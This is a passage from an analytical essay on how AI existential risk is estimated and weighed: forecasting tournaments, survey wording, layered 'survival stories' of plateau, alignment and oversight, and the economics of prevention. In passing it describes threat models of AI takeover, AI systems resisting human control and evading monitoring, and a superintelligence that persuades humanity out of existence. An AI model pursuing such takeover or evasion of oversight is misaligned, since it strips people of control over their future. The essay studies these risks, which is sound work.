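| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
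| Nuclear experts, nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of about eight on the chance that AI would cause extinction, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. But both groups gave a much higher ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for AI than for nuclear war. They seem to have thought that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that a disaster caused by AI was more likely to kill everyone. If that is right, a death toll alone is a worse guide to the risk from AI than to the risk from nuclear weapons, and asking separately about extinction provides information that a single figure for catastrophe would leave out.

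The 25% is a ratio of two medians, not the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction given an AI catastrophe. For example, if three forecasters put catastrophe at 10%, 20% and 40%, and extinction at 5%, 2% and 20% respectively, the median for extinction is 5% and the median for catastrophe is 20%, which gives a ratio of 25%. But none of the three thinks the chance of extinction given a catastrophe is 25%, since two put it at 50% and the other at 10%.

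The tournament's five-year limit for a catastrophe also excludes some slow extinctions, such as one that an AI system could cause over a century by making people infertile. The organisers left climate change out of the questions partly because experts told them it would act too slowly to count. For the same reason, none of these figures covers the slow handover case, in which nobody dies.

Medians also don't show how far individuals disagree. Shendruk reports that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. The highest group median, 4.75%, came from specialists in existential risk in general, not AI experts. People who choose to study existential risk are probably more worried about it to begin with, though they may also know more about it.

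*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes a project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent weeks discussing why they disagreed. The median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, including a steep fall in human well-being. The medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could go very badly wrong, but not in this century, so the figures for 2100 alone would not have shown that they shared much of the other group's worry.

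### How the wording changes the answer

Surveys reach more people than tournaments, but respondents usually spend a few minutes on each question, and small changes in wording can have large effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest such survey of AI researchers, asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

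The narrower question should not have produced the higher estimate, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a cause probably helped people imagine it, which made it seem more likely. An assessor who asks experts about a takeover in vivid detail should expect higher estimates for that reason alone. A third group, whose question added "within the next 100 years", gave a median of 5%, the same as the group asked the broader question without a deadline. Either respondents expected any disaster to come within the century or they paid little attention to the date.

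The same researchers also gave very different dates for two similar milestones. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the gap of nearly seventy years is hard to explain except by how people think about the two words.

Asking for percentages may be a poor way to measure what people believe about very small risks. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, has described an experiment with American college graduates. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "one in so many". Their median was about one in 15 million. It isn't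 obvious that either median reflects what people believe. Many people who type 5% may just mean "unlikely", while examples such as lightning strikes may push people towards tiny numbers. Specialists are more used to probabilities, so their answers would presumably vary less with the format of the question, but anyone who quotes a public survey on extinction should give the exact question along with the answer.

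### Four layers of safety

A survey reports what people believe without showing how they got there. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build a probability from parts that others can dispute one at a time. These philosophers start with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. They describe two ways each could fail:

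- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

They picture the four layers as slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up, so humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail.

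Each layer has its own weakness. AI might hit a technical plateau because language models run short of human text to learn from, but the plateau would have to last for thousands of years, the period Cappelen and colleagues consider. They add that AI could be dangerous without exceeding human intelligence, since millions of human-level systems might run much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would need nearly every country to keep giving up the benefits of better AI, and the line between permitted and forbidden research would be hard to draw. Alignment could fail because AI systems and people compete for resources, or because the systems resist human plans to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI systems become more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable the people and machines doing it can be.

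If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk, but that depends on what counts as significant. Someone who gave each layer a 70% chance of working would put the risk at 0.8%, and 70% doesn't seem unreasonably confident.

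But this multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, and they probably don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fierce international race to build AI. Each layer fails 90% of the time during a race, because companies skip safety tests and governments refuse to sign a ban, and 10% of the time otherwise. Each layer's overall chance of failing is then 50%. But all four fail in 66% of the futures with a race and in only 0.01% of the others, so the overall risk is about 33% instead of 6%.

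Cappelen and colleagues avoid this mistake by supposing, at each layer, that the earlier ones have already failed. They compare it to being stranded on an island that two companies might send a boat to. The relevant chance is that the second company sends a boat *if the first does not*, since a storm that kept one boat in port would probably keep the other there too. An assessor who gave the four layers conditional failure probabilities of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% would put the risk at about 25%. Multiplying these probabilities gives the right result however closely the layers are connected, but they are hard to judge. To estimate the last one, an assessor has to imagine a world with extremely powerful AI, no ban, and systems whose goals give them reason to get rid of people, and then guess how well monitoring would work there.

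Connections between layers can also reduce the risk. After a frightening accident, governments might agree to a ban they would otherwise have rejected, so Cappelen and colleagues suggest that supporters of a ban prepare to make use of such an accident.

"AI Survival Stories" presents survival stories as an alternative to listing the steps that lead to disaster, as Carlsmith does with his six premises. Critics can reject a disaster story by attacking only its most speculative step. With survival stories, sceptics have to say which layer of protection will hold and why. This is useful because optimists' assumptions often go unexamined. Both methods still multiply the probabilities of things that must all happen before humanity is lost. Carlsmith first gave his premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which come to about 5% by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate to more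 than 10%. People who split a story into many steps tend to get a low answer, because they hesitate to give any single step a probability close to 100%.

Multiplying uncertain probabilities can also produce an average far above the risk in most cases. *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest on AI forecasting, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages mislead when people are unsure of each step by several orders of magnitude. Suppose each of the four layers is equally likely to be very weak, with a 90% chance of failing, or very strong, with a 10% chance, and nobody knows which. If every combination is equally likely, the average risk is 6%. But the risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations, and nearly all the danger comes from the few in which three or four layers are weak. The average is still the right figure for someone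 who has to act now and cannot find out more. Bates's point matters most to people who can investigate further, since learning that two layers were strong would show that the risk was below 1%.

The result also depends on what "destroy humanity" covers. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The takeover case clearly counts. The slow handover probably doesn't, because people still choose careers, spouses and holidays even though no election can change much. The alignment layer might even seem to hold there, since every system does what somebody asked.

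Readers can substitute catastrophe for doom, and the paper suggests the term "P(gloom)" for the probability of disasters that kill millions of people. The layers then have to change. For example, a chatbot that helps a small group start a pandemic does not need to be extremely powerful, so a technical plateau would protect people only if it came very early. The paper's results cover thousands of years, so they are not comparable with Hubinger's estimate, which covers ten.

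### No base rate and no track record

Critics of the September statements objected more to Hubinger giving a number than to its size. Shendruk calls such figures a hunch with a percent sign. Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a century of flights, but nobody has a record of extinctions caused by AI. She thinks combining many experts' guesses doesn't help, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that when the public hears "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title, it assumes the number is based on an established science. He thinks people who work on AI should explain what could go wrong without giving a probability.

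Shendruk draws on an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider three possible grounds for a probability: how often similar events have happened, a theory that predicts the event, as physics predicts an asteroid's path, and a forecaster's personal judgement. They argue that there is no suitable set of past events and no adequate theory for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. That leaves judgement, which they think governments should not rely on when nobody can show that the forecasters have any skill at this kind of question.

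Marcus accepts that Coxon could testify to what people at the companies believe, and that the belief is alarming. His narrower complaint is that knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an expert on war or human resilience. He has also never seen a careful account of how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to the death of every human. This is a fair objection to one step in the argument for extinction, though it applies much less to permanent disempowerment.

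There are several possible base rates for human extinction, thousands of times apart, and no agreed way to choose between them. A commenter on *ai might kill everyone*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that puts the risk at a few percent, noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That suggests a chance of extinction of around one in 100,000 per decade, and the commenter's own guess was lower still, at one in ten million. But typical mammals don't build anything more intelligent than themselves. Someone could equally look at the other human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, all of which have since died out. Anyone who is sure that the risk is 0.00001%, or that it is 10%, therefore needs evidence beyond a choice of base rate.

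Leaving out the number, as Gold recommends, also has a drawback, because readers interpret words like "serious" differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If Hubinger had written only that the risk was serious, some readers would have assumed one in a thousand and others one in two, and nobody could have disputed his estimate. A probability can be an honest statement of opinion if it is labeled as one. Hubinger did label his with "I personally think", but few headlines included those words.

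Forecasters also have a limited track record. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions against what had happened. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk somewhat less, particularly if those estimates assumed slow progress. It isn't evidence that the high estimates are right, because someone can be right about how capable AI will become and wrong about how dangerous it will be.

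In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) approaches the question as an outsider. Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, had asked him to advise a new institute, and Gowers says he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He describes the debate as layers, with the arguments that occur to people at once at the bottom, the standard rejoinders above them, and so on upwards. Until recently, he says, his own case against worrying was in the bottom layer. He had thought that an AI system would need wants in order to want to kill everybody. When he put this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on extinction risk, in a three-hour conversation in January 2025, he said little that Yudkowsky hadn't heard before.

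Gowers declines to argue for a particular level of risk. His essay is more useful as a test of both high and low estimates. Anyone who says the danger is negligible should know the usual objections and have an answer to them, and so should anyone who puts it at 30% within five years, a view he reports is not extreme in some circles. An assessor could ask every expert who supplies a number which objection to their estimate they find hardest to answer, and how much they would change the estimate if that objection turned out to be right.

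Gowers also repeats a calculation in favour of acting without certainty. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million. The calculation is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the total risk. But the 0.1% has no better basis than Hubinger's number, since nobody has measured how much mathematicians can reduce the risk. The figure is also ambiguous. Eight million is 0.1% of everyone alive, so Gowers must mean a cut of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. Removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

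### Are smaller catastrophes easier to estimate?

Critics who reject figures for extinction often accept ordinary risk analysis, but some estimates of lesser disasters seem to have no firmer basis. Axios reports a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that asked experts how likely various kinds of catastrophic harm from AI were between 2025 and 2030 if companies carried on as they were. The figure was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. These are also personal judgements about events with no close precedent, though they have the advantage that by 2031 people can look back and see which experts were right. Even then, if governments had imposed strict new rules in 2028, nobody could score the forecasts, because they assume that companies carry on as they were.

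Forecasters have more evidence about pandemics, because there have been many of them. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% on the further assumption that screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory and AI models had stronger safeguards.

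These figures are judgements too, but they are much more useful than a bare p(doom). Anyone can run the virology test, and testers found that an existing model had already reached a level that most of the experts did not expect until after 2030. The estimates are also tied to measures that a government could adopt. Finally, natural epidemics are common enough that specialists know roughly how diseases spread and how many people they kill.

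This advantage shrinks as the disaster gets bigger. The pandemic case kills more than 800 million people, about 8,000 times the study's threshold. To extrapolate from that threshold to the pandemic case, an assessor has to decide how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. If every tenfold increase in deaths made an epidemic half as likely, a 1.5% annual risk would become about 0.1% for the pandemic case. If every tenfold increase made it a tenth as likely, the risk would be about 0.0002%, roughly 500 times lower. Records of past outbreaks help with that choice, but they come mostly from natural diseases, and a virus designed to kill as many people as possible may not follow the same pattern.

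Records of smaller AI failures help even less. Shendruk points to the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 1,600 cases of harm or near harm, from a self-driving car hitting a child to scams with faked videos of a prime minister. People submit these cases by hand, mostly from public reports, so the total reflects how much harm people noticed rather than how often AI systems fail. Engineers can sometimes estimate the chance of a great earthquake from the number of small ones because the same process produces both, but the process behind a fraudulent video probably isn't the one that would produce an AI takeover.

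Leaving aside permanence, the difference between catastrophic and existential estimates is a matter of how well supported they are. An assessor can give a fairly well-supported probability for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths and a rough one for the pandemic case. For the takeover, an assessor can give little more than a range of opinion and the reasons behind it.

Hardly any forecasts cover the slow handover, and the few surveys that mention disempowerment usually combine it with extinction in one question. Forecasters could start with earlier events that people can check. They might estimate the chance that in 2035 a particular ministry could still process a month of disability claims without AI, or that any large country will have taken a major public function back from an AI system by then. Neither estimate would give the probability of permanent disempowerment, but by 2035 people would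 know which forecasters had been right and would have a better reason to trust their forecasts for 2065.

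## Weighing the loss against the cost of preventing it

Someone with a reliable probability for every outcome would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing each one, which depends on how bad it would be. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three possibilities: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The second is worse than the first, and the third is worse than the second. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater.

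Parfit thought most people would say that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because the first difference accounts for nearly all the deaths. He believed the second was very much greater. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing everyone would prevent most of human history.

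### Astronomical value

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), quotes Parfit's comparison and puts numbers on it. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living for a century, then 10¹⁶ people could still be born. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom calls the population estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them raises it to at least 10⁵² lives.

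For this argument, Bostrom assumes that most lives have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. On these assumptions, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost any ordinary good. Bostrom therefore proposes "maxipok", the rule that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presents it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern for humanity and accepts that there are other moral ends.

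In the hypothetical cases, a takeover that killed everyone would kill ten times as many people as the pandemic. If we also count the future lives lost, using Bostrom's conservative estimate, the takeover would be more than ten million times as bad.

### The calculation without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using this argument to guide a democratic government. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The argument also "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. For example, if each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives were worth 10 million dollars, it would be worth paying hundreds of times the world's annual output to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million.

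Shulman and Thornley instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Economists estimate how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, for instance from what they spend on smoke alarms or the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

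A simple illustration shows why the totals are so large. The United States has about 330 million people. If each life is worth 10 million dollars, cutting the risk that all of them die by 0.1 percentage points is worth

330 million × 10 million dollars × 0.001 = 3.3 trillion dollars

The calculation includes no future generations and nobody outside the United States.

Shulman and Thornley are more cautious in their own calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk over the next century. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

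Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays all the costs now and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. On assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

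The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The argument for it is that, among a thousand imagined worlds that fit the present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe within the decade in at least one. That is plausible but impossible to check. The calculation is also little help in deciding how much a government should spend on AI alone. Most of the money would go on measures against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new diseases, while AI safety and governance would receive up to 10 billion dollars.

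In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His main example assumes a one-time 1% risk that AI causes extinction in ten years, and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If only people already alive are counted, the best policy would be to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%.

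Nobody knows whether spending on AI safety works that well, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With his other assumptions unchanged, lowering the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% would also make it zero. His results are therefore more useful for identifying what an assessor needs to find out than for setting a budget. But they show that a government could justify very large spending on extinction risk without any theory of humanity's potential.

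### Where the two calculations part

If ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends large spending, the existential framing matters most when the risk is small or hard to reduce. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, his main estimate of recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of output, and the share of simulations in which the government should spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%.

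On the assumptions behind the 3.3-trillion-dollar illustration, a 400-billion-dollar programme is worthwhile for Americans alive today if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least about one in 8,000. Valuing Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives in the same way lowers that threshold to about one in 250 billion. Between those two figures, only the existential calculation supports the programme. But nobody can tell whether a programme will reduce the risk by one in a million or one in a billion, or even increase it slightly, so an advocate who only has to claim such a small effect could justify almost any proposal.

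The two calculations can also rank the same programmes differently. Suppose a government can reduce either the chance of the pandemic case by 1 percentage point or the chance of a takeover that kills everyone by 0.05 points. At 10 million dollars a life, the pandemic programme is worth 3.3 trillion dollars to Americans and the takeover programme 1.65 trillion. Someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives will value the takeover programme far more. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Measures against nuclear war are therefore good value for saving lives soon, but a lower priority for someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival.

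Another difference concerns refuges, well-equipped shelters where a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild civilisation. They would save very few of the people now alive, so they do badly in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley would fund them as far as citizens are willing to pay for humanity's future, just as people pay to preserve wildernesses they will never visit. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. A refuge makes sense against a disease but would be much less useful against an AI takeover, because the system could look for the people inside.

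Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. A government would adopt cheap and effective measures first, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and better disease monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more.

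This argument is convincing for pandemics, where good measures are already known and quite cheap, but less so for AI. If safety research failed, the remaining option might be to delay advanced AI for decades, which would cost far more than 10 billion dollars. Shulman and Thornley themselves give slowing dangerous technologies as an example of what a government might do even if its citizens had to make extreme sacrifices. The two calculations could then lead to very different policies.

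The two framings also differ completely on the slow handover, which involves no deaths or financial losses. The existential framing gives an assessor a reason to ask citizens how much they would pay to keep the ability to take decisions back from AI. The assessor could then include the answer as Shulman and Thornley include the willingness to pay for refuges.

### When counting only the living favours speed

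Leaving out future generations can also make very high risks acceptable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist, and compares the launch of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and led to cures for ageing, he estimates that they could live for another 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, would increase their life expectancy if

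(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice is usually about when to launch superintelligence rather than whether to. If the risk of human extinction from launching is 20% now but would fall to 10% after 20 years of safety research, an immediate launch would give people alive today an average of 1,120 more years. If they wait, and continue to die at the present rate, about four in ten would die before the launch, and the average would fall to around 780. Someone who counts only people alive today would therefore launch now, but someone who also counts 10¹⁶ future lives would wait, because waiting makes humanity more likely to survive.

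In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to move quickly to highly capable AI and then delay its full release for a few months or years while researchers study the finished system. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and points out that in some cases the models favour an immediate launch even when the risk of doom is 95%. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and defers their interests to later work. Expected years of life are also an incomplete measure of what living people want. For example, many parents would refuse a gamble that gave them centuries of life but was very likely to kill their children.

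The paper is still useful for showing that present people's interests and humanity's long-term interests don't always support the same precautions. They do when a precaution costs only money, but they can conflict when it means forgoing a cure for ageing.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Maxipok has a different problem because it is based only on the chance of survival and leaves out how good the surviving future is. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 essay published by the research organisation Forethought, separates the two with simple algebra.

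Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Set the value of a future with a catastrophe at zero, so that the expected value of the future is P × K. The baseline is what happens if someone wastes the money or time they could have used, and Pb and Kb are its values. If an action x changes them to Px and Kx, its overall impact is

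Px × Kx − Pb × Kb

Adding and subtracting Px × Kb gives

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The first term is the action's existential impact, or how much it raises the chance of having a future, multiplied by the value of that future. The second is its trajectory impact, or how much it changes the value of the future, multiplied by the chance of having one.

The terms can conflict, as with the world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable. If the future without this government is worth 1, the government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, a net change of −0.04. It is still the better choice under Maxipok, which includes only the first term. With the same permanent loss of 5%, the world government would be worth having only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of extinction risk.

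Its costs may be much harder to estimate than its benefits, because people will disagree about whether a more authoritarian government makes the future 5% worse, 50% worse or no worse at all. An assessor who uses the formula still has to choose a figure, but can't treat the loss as zero just because it falls below the threshold for an existential catastrophe. For instance, a variant of the slow handover in which people kept control of half the important decisions might not count as existential, but it could still be a very large trajectory loss.

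### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Bostrom could defend maxipok by assuming that almost every future is either extremely good or nearly worthless, and that nothing people do could produce one in between. Trajectory impact would then always be small, and someone who concentrated on avoiding existential catastrophe would rarely miss anything important. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption "Dichotomy" and considers three reasons for believing it.

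Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is valuable and bring it about, but people who know what is right do not always do it. A dictator who ruled the world permanently might learn what was morally best and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

Alternatively, there might be a limit to how good things can get. If a future with a hundred billion free, safe and wonderfully happy people is already close to the best possible, many other futures will be close to it too. Suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. A utopia ten times bigger might not be ten times better, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem about ten times worse. Bad futures would then vary enormously, and making one less bad would be a large improvement. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance that somebody filled them with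 suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so this view might favour extinction over maxipok.

The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than nearly any other, which would make every other future almost worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about this. It cites a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second, but notes that sensations usually grow much more slowly than their causes.

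Even if one of these reasons were right, different groups might divide the future's resources. If people with excellent values controlled 30% of the resources and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and raising that share to 31% would do an enormous amount of good. This is the most persuasive objection to Dichotomy because it doesn't require settling what is valuable. Powerful groups have nearly always had to share the world with others, so it would be surprising if the future had to have either nearly all of its possible value or almost none.

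Another defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, because every other change eventually fades. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that AI could make other changes permanent. An AI system enforcing a constitution could keep copies of itself in many places and check them against the original to keep its goals from drifting. According to the essay, this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. The essay adds that anyone who believed that everything short of extinction fades would have little reason to work on AI alignment, because a civilisation that began with humans would survive even if AI systems replaced humanity.

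### How high risk lowers the value of prevention

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will probably have a very long future. Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should expect to gain from preventing any one catastrophe.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

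v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose that people now can halve the risk for this century but cannot affect the risk in later ones. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, this one and an average of four more. Halving the risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 0.1 × 5, or half a century. If the risk is 2% per century, surviving is worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by only 1 point, which is also worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth no more than one century.

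Reducing the risk by a fixed amount is worth less to a pessimist, who thinks the risk is high, than to an optimist. Cutting it by 1 percentage point is worth half the value of a century if the risk starts at 2%, but only a twentieth if it starts at 20%. Assuming that life keeps improving raises the value of reducing the risk, but much more for the optimist. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century at a 20% risk, and almost 50,000 times at 0.2%.

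Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's conservative estimate. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep extinction risk to about two in a million per century. Reaching that from 20% would mean cutting the risk by a factor of about 100,000, although Bostrom describes the gain as a millionth of a percentage point.

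Thorstad also recalculates the value of a 250-billion-dollar biosecurity programme. An earlier estimate of its cost was 18 to 50 dollars per year of life saved, compared with about 100 dollars for the best global health charities. If the world faces a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between 7,100 and 20,000 dollars, because something else will probably kill the people the programme saves. If the total risk is 1%, the cost stays at 18 to 50 dollars.

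The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which many people credit to Carl Sagan, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries. Halving this century's risk is then worth 100 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 20%. But this value falls quickly if the dangerous period is longer, to about 41 centuries if it lasts five centuries and only about two if it lasts twenty.

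Thorstad thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. AI could make it true, since an aligned superintelligence might protect people from engineered diseases and help to prevent wars. But AI could also keep producing dangerous inventions for as long as people used it. The hypothesis is more plausible for an AI takeover than for pandemics, because people may face the danger of building the first superintelligence only once, whereas new diseases can appear in any century. Still, arguments that rely on astronomical value require the total risk to become very low and stay low for an extremely long time, and nobody has good evidence about whether it will.

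None of this affects the case for protecting people alive now. A child saved from a pandemic this year benefits even if an asteroid hits the Earth in 500 years. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the existential calculation much more than it weakens Shulman and Thornley's or Jones's.

### Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

Both the large and the small estimates so far assume that more human lives would be good. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) examines views that reject this assumption. Torres is sceptical that AI will cause extinction, but considers how bad it would be if a superintelligence with misaligned values killed everyone within a week.

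Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process by which humanity dies out, from "Being Extinct", the state afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths, but people disagree about whether Being Extinct would make extinction any worse.

On "equivalence views", extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, because nobody is left afterwards to be worse off. An equivalence theorist would reject Parfit's claim and see the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying as one more percentage point of deaths. On "further-loss views", which include Parfit's and Bostrom's, the end of humanity is a separate loss, and often a much greater one. On "pro-extinctionist views", a world without people would be better than one in which humanity continues, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or because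 humans do so much damage to the rest of nature.

The differences show in a case Torres imagines, where a superintelligence uses good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone that having children is wrong. Nobody is forced or killed, and humanity dies out over 120 years.

| View | AI kills everyone | AI persuades everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Not bad |
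| Further-loss | Terrible, and usually most of all because humanity has no future | Very bad |
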